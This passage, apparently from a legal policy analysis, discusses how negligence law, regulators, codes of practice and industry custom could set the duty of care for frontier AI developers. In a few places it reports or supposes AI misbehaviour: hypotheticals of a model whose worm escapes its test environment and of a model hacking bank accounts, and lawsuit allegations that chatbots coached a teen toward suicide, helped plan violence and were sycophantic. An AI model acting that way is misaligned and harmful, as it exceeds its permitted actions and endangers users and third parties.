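Most precautions only reduce a risk, so P should be the reduction in probability that the precaution achieves. In a hypothetical example, delaying a model's release for further safety work would cost the developer $40 million and cut the chance of a disaster by 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000. If the disaster would cause $1 billion in losses, the delay would prevent $0.5 million in expected losses, and negligence law doesn't require it. If the disaster would cause $100 billion in losses, the delay would prevent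 $50 million in expected losses, and the developer must wait.

The table shows how quickly the answer changes with other estimates.

| Loss from the disaster | Delay cuts risk by 0.01 points | By 0.05 points | By 0.25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.1 million | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |
| $20 billion | $2 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| $100 billion | $10 million | $50 million | $250 million |

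*Expected loss avoided by the delay, in invented figures. The formula requires the $40 million delay only where the figure exceeds $40 million.*

Two honest experts could easily disagree by a factor of five about the effect of a few more weeks of testing. If the potential loss is $100 billion, that disagreement is enough to change the delay from clearly required to clearly unnecessary. Nobody has reliable figures for either the effect of testing or the size of the loss. Insurers can count millions of car accidents, but there is no comparable record of catastrophes caused by frontier models. B is also debatable, because a delay burdens users as well as the developer, unless the model turns out to be dangerous.

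The formula is more useful for cheap precautions. A $50,000 test that reduced the risk by the same 0.05 points would be worth its cost even for a $1 billion disaster, and that would hold even if the estimates were off by a factor of nine. Courts may therefore decide fairly early whether inexpensive safeguards are required, while leaving developers unsure about expensive ones, such as long delays. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's benchmark, the formula applies to one precaution at a time.

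Judges usually tell jurors to consider what a reasonably careful person would do, not to multiply the probability of harm by its severity. Jurors therefore don't have to rely on invented probabilities, but it is even harder to tell from a verdict how they weighed the cost of a precaution.

### The chatbot lawsuits

The best-known American negligence claims over general-purpose AI concern what chatbots told vulnerable people. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the plaintiffs as applying familiar doctrines, including negligence and strict product liability, to a new kind of harm. Under strict liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful.

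The most detailed early ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. She also sued the company's founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim, so the ruling did not establish that anyone had been careless.

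The judge found no authority for Garcia's argument that the company owed her son a duty because of its control over Character.AI. A hospital may owe such a duty to a patient in its custody, but the company did not have custody of Setzer. But the judge accepted the broader ground that Florida law imposes a duty on those who create a foreseeable risk of harming others and can control that risk. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew about the dangers when they released the service.

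Garcia complained that the service did not confirm users' ages, lacked a way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. The judge treated Character.AI as a product so far as her claims arose from these design choices, but not so far as they arose from the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. She didn't decide whether a careful company would have verified ages, or how.

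A higher court might have made the ruling on duty binding in later cases. But a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a claim, as the free-speech group FIRE explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

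Google and Character also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms that the court documents did not disclose, the Jamaica Gleaner reported in *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). The settlements may have compensated the families and persuaded other companies to change their products, but they did not show those companies which change would have been enough.

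The *Garcia* ruling still encourages other plaintiffs, and lawyers can cite it as persuasive authority. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, predicted that it would lead to more lawsuits but warned that early wins like this one might offer false hope. That caution is reasonable, because a plaintiff who gets past a motion to dismiss still has to prove breach and causation.

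Causation is already a central issue in the claims against OpenAI. Adam Raine's family alleges that ChatGPT coached the 16-year-old to kill himself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI replied in November 2025 that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. If the case went to a jury, it might have to decide whether repeated advice to seek help is a sufficient precaution when the chatbot keeps the conversation going.

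San Francisco judge Stephen M. Murphy granted a request to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI in California's state courts, including the Raine case, and paused them until a trial judge was assigned (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the eight cases discussed in the lawyers' request, five of which involved deaths. In four of the eight, plaintiffs argued negligence per se, which treats the violation of a safety statute as proof of carelessness. If that argument succeeds, the statute defines the required conduct, so the jury doesn't have to.

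The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequately testing how its "sycophantic design", its tendency to agree with users, would affect users' mental health, according to the National Law Review. This allegation is closer to the duties in frontier AI bills than the dispute over age checks is, because it concerns what a company should test before release. Developers could learn something about testing in general from a reasoned appeal decision on it.

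A related federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, concerns the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the case because of a similar one in state court. He refused in April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, the Daily Journal (2026) reported. Courthouse News reported that he also accused the company of repeatedly misstating the law. Both cases include negligence claims, but the ruling was procedural and did not define OpenAI's duty.

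The duty question is harder when a user attacks someone else. One lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT helped a North Carolina woman plan to murder her husband (Law360, *ChatGPT Murder Plot*). A widow has also sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 Florida State University shooting that killed her husband. OpenAI answered that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has also argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

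The outcome of the widow's case could matter more to frontier AI than the self-harm cases, because many feared catastrophes involve a criminal using a model against strangers. *Garcia* offers her some support, since the judge based the duty on creating a foreseeable risk. But *Garcia* concerned harm to the service's own user, and another judge could treat a violent third party differently.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 over a range of alleged violations, and that private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that week. That autumn, the legal organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three negligence suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

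With this many cases, appellate courts are more likely to give some guidance. Their first rulings will probably concern chatbots' conversations with vulnerable people, because the injuries already before the courts involve such conversations. An engineer deciding how long to test a model for biological weapons risks could learn from such rulings that developers owe a duty, and perhaps that they must investigate known risks, but not how many days of testing are enough.

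### Whether negligence suits frontier AI

Negligence law covers dangers that legislators never thought of. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a company whose researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. In another example, a user tells a model to make money and the model hacks into bank accounts. No statute has to mention worms or bank accounts, because the company already has a general duty to take reasonable care. A court can also consider precautions that did not exist when a regulator last updated its rules.

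They add that companies may find it harder to influence many courts in different states than one central regulator. The threat of a long lawsuit can change a company's behaviour even if the case settles. A company doesn't need to know exactly where the legal limit is to see that releasing a powerful model without any safety testing would be risky.

But negligence law applies only after an injury. Choi compares this with a driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone. The driver may get a traffic ticket but is not liable in negligence. Similarly, a developer could take a serious risk with every release and never face a court decision on its conduct, as long as no one was injured. This matters more for catastrophes than for common harms, because early cases about common harms can protect later users.

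The money at stake may also be too small to change the company's decision. Suppose the developer in the earlier example is worth $20 billion and the possible loss is $100 billion. Hand's formula still requires the $40 million delay, because the delay avoids $50 million in expected losses. But the company cannot pay more than it has, so the delay reduces its own expected liability by at most 0.05% of $20 billion, or $10 million. A company that considers only its own costs would release the model early. Judges may weaken the incentive further, because they sometimes limit liability that seems enormous or indeterminate.

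Hindsight can distort the decision in the other direction. Jurors are supposed to judge a developer by what it could reasonably have known before release, but they will know that the disaster happened. A risk that looked like one in 10,000 may seem obvious to them, especially if an employee once warned about it. In *Garcia*, allegations that the companies knew about the dangers helped the plaintiff establish a duty. Evidence of such knowledge is fair to use and often important, but it could make a cautious lawyer reluctant to let researchers write down every remote concern, which would be bad for safety.

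Choi argues that the reasonableness standard also works less well where experts disagree about good practice. For this reason, attempts to define reasonable software development have failed for years. Choi suggests that courts might instead judge AI developers by professional custom, as they do doctors, at least while practices are changing quickly.

The law could also continue to vary by state, as it did for the economic loss rule. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that gun manufacturers' liability for mass shootings varies considerably between states, and expect that courts could disagree in the same way about developers whose models criminals misuse. The eight attorneys general have already filed separate cases that share large identical passages, so eight courts may soon interpret much the same allegations. A developer that releases one model nationwide could handle some differences by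 following the strictest state's law. That works if one state requires two weeks of testing and another requires four, but not if one court expects a company to monitor private conversations and another treats the monitoring as an invasion of privacy.

Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that negligence and related claims should supplement regulation, and that regulation is probably the better choice if only one is possible. The evidence supports them, at least on what developers must do before a release. Courts can punish a company that ignored an obvious and inexpensive precaution, even one that no regulator had thought to require. They are much less likely to tell a careful company in time whether it should spend another $40 million on testing.

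## Official guidance and delegated rules

Regulators can explain a vague duty to every company at once, before anyone gets hurt. How far a company can rely on the explanation depends on its legal force.

Informal guidance has the least legal force. A company can ignore it without breaking the law, although it may need a good explanation after an accident. Following the guidance will usually keep the company out of trouble with the regulator that wrote it, but a court may read the law differently. Japan's guidance on copyright and AI training works this way. The recitals of an EU law, where legislators give their reasons, have a similar status. They aren't binding, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles.

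A code of practice carries more weight if a statute attaches consequences to it. Britain has approved codes for workplace safety, and an employer commits no offence merely by departing from one. But if an employer is prosecuted for breaching a duty that the code covers, and prosecutors show that it did not follow the code on that point, the court treats the breach as proved unless the employer met the duty in some other way.

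Technical standards can have a stronger legal effect if they carry a presumption of conformity, as officially recognised ones do under the EU AI Act. A provider that uses its own method instead has to show that the method is good enough. For some biometric systems, the provider must also have an outside body assess the product.

Binding regulations leave companies the least choice, because a company that breaks one can face a penalty even if its own method was just as safe. Following a regulation satisfies the regulator, but it doesn't always protect a company from a negligence claim, because courts often treat regulations as a minimum.

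| Instrument | If a company follows it | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Informal guidance | Enforcement is less likely, but courts may disagree | No violation in itself |
| Code of practice with statutory effect | It can use the code to show compliance | It must show compliance another way |
| Technical standard with presumption of conformity | Authorities presume compliance unless evidence shows otherwise | It must prove its own method, sometimes to an outside assessor |
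| Binding regulation | It meets that requirement, though not always the duty of care | Violation, even if nobody was harmed |

A text's legal force does not determine how detailed it is. A binding regulation may say only that records must be "adequate", while a leaflet with no legal force may give exact figures.

### "Reasonably practicable" in Britain

British safety law shows how courts and officials can give an open-ended phrase a specific meaning over several decades. The leading case began when part of an underground road in a coal mine collapsed and killed a man named Edwards. His widow sued the National Coal Board, which argued that shoring up the road would have cost too much, according to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*.

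The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of such roads secure. An owner could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid the breach, as CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) summarises the law. The Court of Appeal decided for the widow in 1949. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner can refuse a precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

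The *Edwards* test is stricter than Learned Hand's formula. If a precaution costs C and avoids expected losses of R, the test requires it unless C exceeds k × R, where k is well above one. Hand's formula in effect sets k at one.

The developer in the earlier example could delay a release at a cost of $40 million. If the delay would avoid $10 million in expected losses, Hand's formula does not require it. With a k of three, the *Edwards* test doesn't either, because the limit is $30 million. With a k of five, the limit is $50 million and the developer must wait. The burden of proof also differs. An injured person who cannot show how much a precaution would have helped will probably lose a negligence case, but under *Edwards* the company bears the risk of missing evidence.

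Parliament built the general duties of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 around the same phrase. The Health and Safety Executive, or HSE, enforces them and has published the guidance it gives its inspectors on reducing risk "as low as is reasonably practicable", which safety engineers shorten to ALARP. HSE acknowledges that courts have offered little guidance on the phrase and that they have the last word, but it has filled several gaps:

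- A company cannot refuse a precaution because it is short of money. HSE ignores the company's size and finances, so that competitors face the same demands.
- If several options are affordable in this sense, the company must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper.
- The greater the risk, the larger k should be. HSE believes this is right but says no authoritative case has settled it.
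- One accident that kills ten people counts for more than ten accidents that kill one person each. Courts have given no guidance on this either.
- An old plant may keep a higher level of risk than a new one, because adding a safeguard later can cost far more than designing it in.

Most of these points would help an AI developer. But HSE has never set a figure for k, so the developer in the example still would not know whether to delay its release.

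That hardly matters in everyday cases, because inspectors mostly compare what a company does with good practice that HSE has already accepted. A company that follows that practice rarely has to calculate anything, although its legal duty stays the same. HSE warns that a practice may be universal in an industry and still not be good enough, and it reviews what it accepts as technology improves. The phrase therefore became concrete largely through documents about particular hazards.

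That method depends on having good practice to write down. Where none exists, HSE expects a company to make its own explicit case, and notes that this is especially likely with major investments in safety. Frontier AI largely lacks established good practice, so a regulator that copied the British approach now would have the *Edwards* test but few of the documents that make it easy to use.

The test itself is also open to challenge. *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, in the trade magazine SHP, points out that HSE relies on *Edwards* in criminal enforcement, although the case was a personal-injury claim that predates the 1974 Act. In *Baker*, a 2011 Supreme Court case about older factory legislation, Lord Mance criticised the gross-disproportion test as an unjustified addition to the statute. HSE's guidance still uses the test, so an employer that follows it may be doing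 more than some judges would demand. This is good for safety, but it shows that 60 years of use had not fully settled the meaning of the phrase.

### Whether the EU AI Act means the same

Teichmann (2025), in *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, argues that the Act's rules for high-risk systems should be read in light of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). A provider would have to keep reducing risk until the burden of the next measure was grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and the remaining risk could then count as "acceptable". Teichmann connects this to the Act's references to the "state of the art". As better safeguards appear, further reductions become practicable, so a risk that was acceptable in 2026 may no longer be so in 2028.

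Parts of the Act support this reading. It calls for "appropriate" measures, and EU law has a general principle that obligations should go no further than their purpose requires. The Commission's first draft covered all foreseeable risks, while the final text covers only reasonably foreseeable ones.

But the Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design. That phrase looks closer to "physically possible", which Asquith contrasted with "reasonably practicable". Suppose a hospital triage tool has a rare fault, and a redesign would cost €6 million and avoid €1 million in expected harm. With a k of three, ALARP would let the provider leave the fault alone. The Act, read literally, would require the redesign because engineers know how to do it. Engineers can nearly always reduce a risk a little further at some price, so courts may well avoid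 the literal reading, but they would then be applying a weaker duty than the text states.

A risk can be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and still be very high, if no practicable measure would reduce it further. Teichmann accepts that a provider should not deploy a system whose risk remains unacceptable after state-of-the-art mitigation. This is sensible, but it requires a separate standard for what is "acceptable", which ALARP cannot supply.

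*Truly risk based regulation of artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that the EU's medical device rules allow some risks when a product's benefits outweigh them, and criticises the AI Act for lacking a comparable analysis. EU legislators could evidently have written such a trade-off into the AI Act if they had wanted one. Trade-offs are also poorly suited to some harms. For example, an employer could hardly defend an unlawfully discriminatory hiring tool by arguing that fixing it would cost too much. Teichmann recognises that such harms have no numerical threshold and suggests judging them by legal standards such as non-discrimination.

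The EU's highest court has considered the British phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" once, in a workplace safety case. The Commission argued that the phrase was too lenient towards British employers under an EU directive. In 2007 the Court dismissed the case because the Commission had not proved its claim. The phrase stayed in British law, but the Court did not adopt it as the meaning of EU law. ALARP therefore seems a reasonable guide to physical safety risks under the Act, but a weaker guide to the Act as a whole.

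### The EU code for general-purpose models

Frontier developers in the EU rely mainly on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk.

The Code defines the Act's "state of the art" as the forefront of current research and technology, which goes beyond ordinary best practice, so a signatory cannot simply copy its competitors. The chapter then sets out procedures for meeting that standard. Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

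Testers must try hard to bring out what a model can do, because a criminal would. If a model refuses to help with a weapon only because of its safety training, a test that stops at the refusal provides little evidence of the model's abilities. Companies must also generally bring in independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as for a model similar to one already shown to be safe. They must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model and make a first report on a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

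The chapter also brings back the idea of acceptable risk, which the Act leaves out for these models. Each company must define measurable risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do, explain which risks it would accept, and hold back a model that fails its criteria. Because each company writes its own criteria, one might set its biological weapons limit at meaningful help to a novice, and another at meaningful help to a trained biologist. The same model could then be too dangerous for the first company to release and acceptable to the second. The AI Office can object, and its objections may eventually produce a common limit.

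It is also not settled how much testing is enough. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) calls it a regulatory challenge to ensure that these evaluations are meaningful, in the context of the wider aim of managing risk without holding back innovation.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Signatories can use the Code to show that they meet their duties. Meta has the same duties but must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it meets them. This gives companies a fairly strong reason to sign without forcing them to.

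The Act treats the Code as a stopgap until European standards bodies produce a harmonised standard, which would bring a presumption of conformity. These bodies have concentrated on high-risk systems and missed their 2025 deadlines. The Commission cited the missing standards when it proposed delaying the high-risk duties. The delay is now law under a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 and is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can instead issue its own "common specifications".

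The duties on general-purpose models went ahead. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers, test models itself, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission publishes the reasons for its decisions, other companies will learn how it interprets "adequate" and "state of the art". Companies can also challenge its decisions in the EU courts, which are free to disagree with the Code.

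### New York's rulemaking power

In New York, DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services, holds the rulemaking power under the amended RAISE Act. Section 1429 of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* also lets it consider new reporting or publication requirements. The department has done this kind of work before, and DWT thinks it may seek a leading role in AI, as it did in cybersecurity.

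The act requires a large developer to describe "in detail" in its framework how it handles matters such as testing and outside assessment. DIGIT could specify how much detail is required. A company whose framework promises only "whatever testing it judges sufficient" might then have to state a minimum number of testing hours and name the kinds of risk it will test for. It could still choose a low number, but it would have to publish that number and keep to it.

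A rule requiring 200 hours of testing from every developer would be harder to defend, because the act is mainly about disclosure. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down smoking restrictions that a state health council had adopted, partly because the legislature had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the subject. A developer could make a similar argument, since the legislature passed a duty to have appropriate safeguards and then removed it.

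The act also provides an unusual way for guidance to become binding. DIGIT may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if it is at least roughly as strict as New York's own requirement. A developer that chooses to follow the designated document counts as complying with the state's reporting duty. Once a developer has made that choice, failing to follow the document violates New York law, even if the document is only federal guidance.

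DIGIT is still a small office. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT opened registration for large developers on 10 November, and a week later the state attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit that was still hiring (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Writing good rules on testing would take expertise that these offices are only starting to acquire.

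### Rulemaking and licensed evaluators in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would give a new federal official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to complete each of three sets of rules, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. One would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Another would govern how independent verification organisations (IVOs) get and keep their licences. The third would define when a change to a model or framework is large enough to trigger new duties, such as publishing another report.

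The minimum requirements would probably matter most to engineers, because a company whose framework fell below the federal minimum would be in violation even if it followed that framework.

The timetable looks optimistic. The under secretary would have to publish draft rules, invite comments and consider them when writing the final version. If drafting takes 60 days and the comment period another 60, a newly created office has 60 days left to read the comments and finish the rules. Agencies often miss such deadlines, and until the rules were final, companies would have little guidance beyond the text of the statute.

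For very large developers, IVOs would supply much of the detail. Each developer would choose an IVO and give it access to internal records. Every six months, the IVO would send its assessment to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, as Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation explains. This would stop a developer from hiding a bad result. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary.

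King favours this arrangement because Congress would not have to write today's technical methods into a statute. Competing IVOs could improve their methods as models changed, and the Commerce Department could revoke the licence of any that did poor work. The idea resembles the "regulatory markets" that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed in 2023, in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete over how to reach them.

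Competition among IVOs could also give "acceptable" several meanings. One IVO might require strong evidence that a model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, while another accepts the developer's own tests. The under secretary could reduce these differences when approving methods, but only by deciding some of the technical questions that the bill's supporters want to leave to IVOs. Other companies may also learn little from the IVOs' assessments. The sponsors' summary provides for a redacted public version of the annual compliance audit but does not mention one for the IVO's assessment.

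King identifies two gaps in coverage. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but not lower it, so the law might not cover a company that found a way to train an equally dangerous model with less computing power. The tiers also depend on both revenue and spending, so a research company that had spent $15 billion and sold nothing would fall outside both upper tiers and would never be assessed by an IVO.

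### After *Loper Bright*

Federal rules are also uncertain because judges no longer have to accept a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. They did so for 40 years under a 1984 decision known as *Chevron*, until the Supreme Court ended the practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and they may consider the agency's view only for its power to persuade.

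Official interpretations of "reasonable" or "appropriate" can still matter, because the Court also recognised that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion on purpose, and mentioned words such as these as one way of doing so. Judges then check that the agency stayed within its authority and gave good reasons, but leave the choice itself to the agency.

Courts could therefore treat two rules under the FRONTIER Act differently. The bill expressly requires the under secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a court would probably allow some latitude over what those requirements contain. But the bill itself defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", by comparing a model's anticipated benefits with its catastrophic risk. If the under secretary ruled that a developer's own profits do not count as benefits, a judge could simply disagree, and an IVO that had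 relied on the ruling would have to change its method.

*Loper Bright* gives companies more reason to challenge rules they dislike, and a rule's meaning may stay uncertain during an appeal. But the decision can also make meaning more stable. Under *Chevron*, a new administration could often replace one reasonable interpretation with another. Now, once a court has settled the best reading of a statute, later administrations generally have to follow it. This stability has a drawback when the technology changes fast, because the first reading may come from a judge who has considered only one model in a single dispute.

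The decision does not govern New York courts when they review a state agency under state law. It affects informal federal guidance less than formal rules, because courts had usually not given such guidance full *Chevron* deference.

### Testing under an unpublished framework

The US government also tests frontier models before release, but it has not published the framework it uses. This means officials can settle one company's case without other companies learning what they required. Suppose officials ask Company A to hold back a model for three weeks while it fixes a weakness that helps users attack computer networks. Company A learns what satisfied them, but Company B, which is about to finish a similar model, learns at most that its competitor was late. Company B cannot fix the same weakness in advance or tell whether officials later treat it more harshly than Company A.

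Some secrecy is justified, because if officials published their exact test questions, developers could train models to pass them and attackers would learn which weaknesses to look for. But officials could still publish the criteria and anonymous summaries of past decisions. HSE published its inspectors' guidance for the sake of openness, even though it does not expect the average employer to read it. ARI's complaint about "unspecified criteria" would be much weaker if the US government published similar guidance.

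New York will face a milder version of this problem. Reports of critical safety incidents are exempt from its public records law, but from 2028 DIGIT must produce an annual report with anonymised information about them. If the report explains what went wrong and what would have prevented it, developers could learn from incidents at other companies without knowing which company was involved.

### Capture, delay and legitimacy

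Regulators may come to serve the companies they regulate, which political scientists call capture. Frontier AI regulators are especially vulnerable because few people outside the developers understand the technology well, and officials may hope to work for a developer later. Company engineers also have the time and knowledge to shape technical standards, while a small charity may struggle to attend the meetings where they are drafted.

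Funding can affect the independence of a regulator or evaluator. New York will charge large developers for the cost of running DIGIT, but a developer cannot withhold the money or take it to a friendlier regulator. An IVO's client can hire a different IVO. King expects developers to avoid IVOs with a reputation for incompetence, which is plausible, but a developer in a hurry may also avoid one with a reputation for strictness. The threat of losing a licence deters bad work only if the Commerce Department notices it. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless IVO could keep a clean record for years.

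To address this, the FRONTIER Act calls for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on IVOs' independence. The reports would help to expose a problem, but perhaps only after developers had settled into comfortable relationships with IVOs. Having the under secretary assign IVOs to developers would address the incentive more directly.

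Delay is a serious objection to formal rules and standards, as the EU's missing standards show, although negligence cases are often even slower. Guidance is less prone to delay because officials can revise it in weeks, and the EU Code came out within a year of the Act's entry into force. Regulators can issue provisional guidance early and replace it with binding rules once they know more, as long as companies that followed the guidance in good faith do not face penalties for it.

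Some object that delegation lacks democratic legitimacy because voters never chose the people who make these decisions. How much risk of catastrophe a society should accept is a political question, and a standards committee or a licensed company has no special right to answer it. The problem used to be especially clear with harmonised standards, because people often had to pay to read them. In 2024 the EU's highest court held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing several toy safety standards, because they form part of EU law.

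Public consultation and published reasons answer part of this objection, and a legislature can always overrule a regulator. Under a bare framework law, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable, and voters did not choose its executives either. The objection is stronger against wide delegation than against delegation in general. A legislature can set the acceptable level of risk itself and leave officials to work out which tests would show that a model meets it. The FRONTIER Act attempts this division, but its comparison of benefits with catastrophic risk is so open-ended that whoever chooses how to measure them will also make much of the political decision.

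## Industry practice as a measure of care

Companies decide how carefully to test and guard their models long before a court or regulator tells them what is required. Those decisions can later become evidence of what a careful company does. Lawyers call a trade's established practice its custom, and people use custom to support three different claims.

Suppose six of eight frontier developers give outside testers two weeks with each new model, and the other two allow no outside testing. Someone injured by a model from one of those two could cite the six as proof that outside testing is feasible. They could also argue that the practice is evidence of what is reasonable, since six well-informed companies presumably had a good reason to pay for it. But if someone sued one of the six, that company might claim that the two-week practice defines reasonable care, so a court could not require three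 weeks.

A single company's practice can be enough to show that a precaution is feasible. A practice is stronger evidence of what is reasonable if many companies chose it independently. But if custom defines reasonable care, the industry decides how careful it has to be, and American courts rarely allow that.

### The tugs without radios

The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), decided by Learned Hand, the judge who later wrote the formula for weighing precautions. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia towards New York passed a sheltered anchorage, the Delaware Breakwater, around midnight in fair weather. A gale caught them off New Jersey the next day, and each tug lost a barge.

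Four other tows took shelter that afternoon after an earlier forecast, and a radio forecast that evening predicted stronger winds. The tugs' masters had their own radios on board, but the sets weren't working, and the tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked them. Hand concluded that prudent masters who heard the evening forecast would also have taken shelter, and he held the owner liable.

The obvious defence was that most tug owners did not supply radios either. Hand replied that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

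*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes going without a working radio as common practice at the time of *The T.J. Hooper*. That is fair, but Judge Hand found no settled custom either way. One shipping line supplied radios and the rest left it to their crews, so he could hold that this line was right and the others "too slack". His famous remark that a whole calling may lag in adopting new devices went further than the case required.

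The narrower ruling may matter more for AI, because developers' practices are also divided. It suggests that a court can hold most of an industry to the practice of its most careful member. But Hand also had good evidence for requiring radios, which were cheaper and more clearly effective than most AI precautions. The master of one tug said that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had received such a forecast.

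A company is in a weaker position if most of its competitors take a precaution that it omits. In a New York case, a glass shower door shattered in a rented flat in 1976, and there was evidence that landlords had customarily installed safety glass since at least 1965. The jury's verdict led to a judgment of $240,000, according to Lumen Learning's *Use of Custom*. New York's highest court heard the case in 1982 and treated such a custom as powerful evidence of reasonable care but not as its definition.

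### Why doctors receive more deference

Medical malpractice law gives custom much more weight. A doctor generally has to show the skill and care that members of the profession in good standing ordinarily use, and expert witnesses tell jurors what that standard is. A doctor who followed accepted practice will usually win, even if the jurors think one more test would have been worth its cost. Some states have moved away from this approach, but professional custom is still decisive in many cases in most of those states.

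Choi suggests that courts might judge AI developers by professional custom, which would extend to them the deference that doctors receive. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, doubt that courts will agree. Doctors need a licence, and a medical board can take it away. AI engineers don't belong to a licensed profession that regulates itself in this way, so people exposed to a dangerous model lack a protection that patients have.

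Doctors can compare the results of treating very large numbers of patients, whereas AI companies began publishing safety frameworks only in September 2023. Hurwitz and Lu argue more generally that the value of custom comes largely from what a trade has learned over time, and that a new industry has had little time to learn.

Even in medicine, courts have sometimes helped create the custom. Judges began admitting X-ray images as evidence in 1897, when many doctors still saw the technique as an interesting toy. Surgeons were soon advised to take X-rays in difficult cases, if only to protect themselves against lawsuits, and this later came to count as good medical practice.

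### What 107 cases suggest

Hurwitz and Lu searched the legal database Westlaw for phrases such as "industry standard" in connection with liability, and selected 107 cases with relevant discussions of such standards. Their definition of "standards" includes technical standards, regulations, company policies and customs. The products in these cases include ladders, forklifts and bicycle helmets.

Their main finding is that compliance with a standard is "almost never conclusive", and that breaking one is rarely enough to establish liability. A standard's weight as evidence depends largely on what a party is trying to prove. In a case about a machine's stability, a federal appeals court allowed evidence of a technical standard published after the machine was made, because it helped show that a safer design had been feasible. But Mississippi's highest court held that a standard published in 1975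 could not, by itself, prove what was widely known in 1974.

The same distinction could matter for AI if, for example, a standards body published a better test for biological weapons risks in 2027. Someone injured by a 2026 model might use that test to show that better testing had been possible, but would need other evidence that the developer should have known about it.

Legislatures sometimes give compliance more weight. Michigan had a statute that, with some exceptions, protected drug makers from liability if the federal regulator had approved the drug. Texas gives weaker protection to carmakers that meet federal safety standards, because an injured person can overcome it by showing that the standard was inadequate. Pennsylvania courts, by contrast, exclude evidence of compliance in strict liability cases over a product's design because it draws attention away from the product and towards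 the company's conduct.

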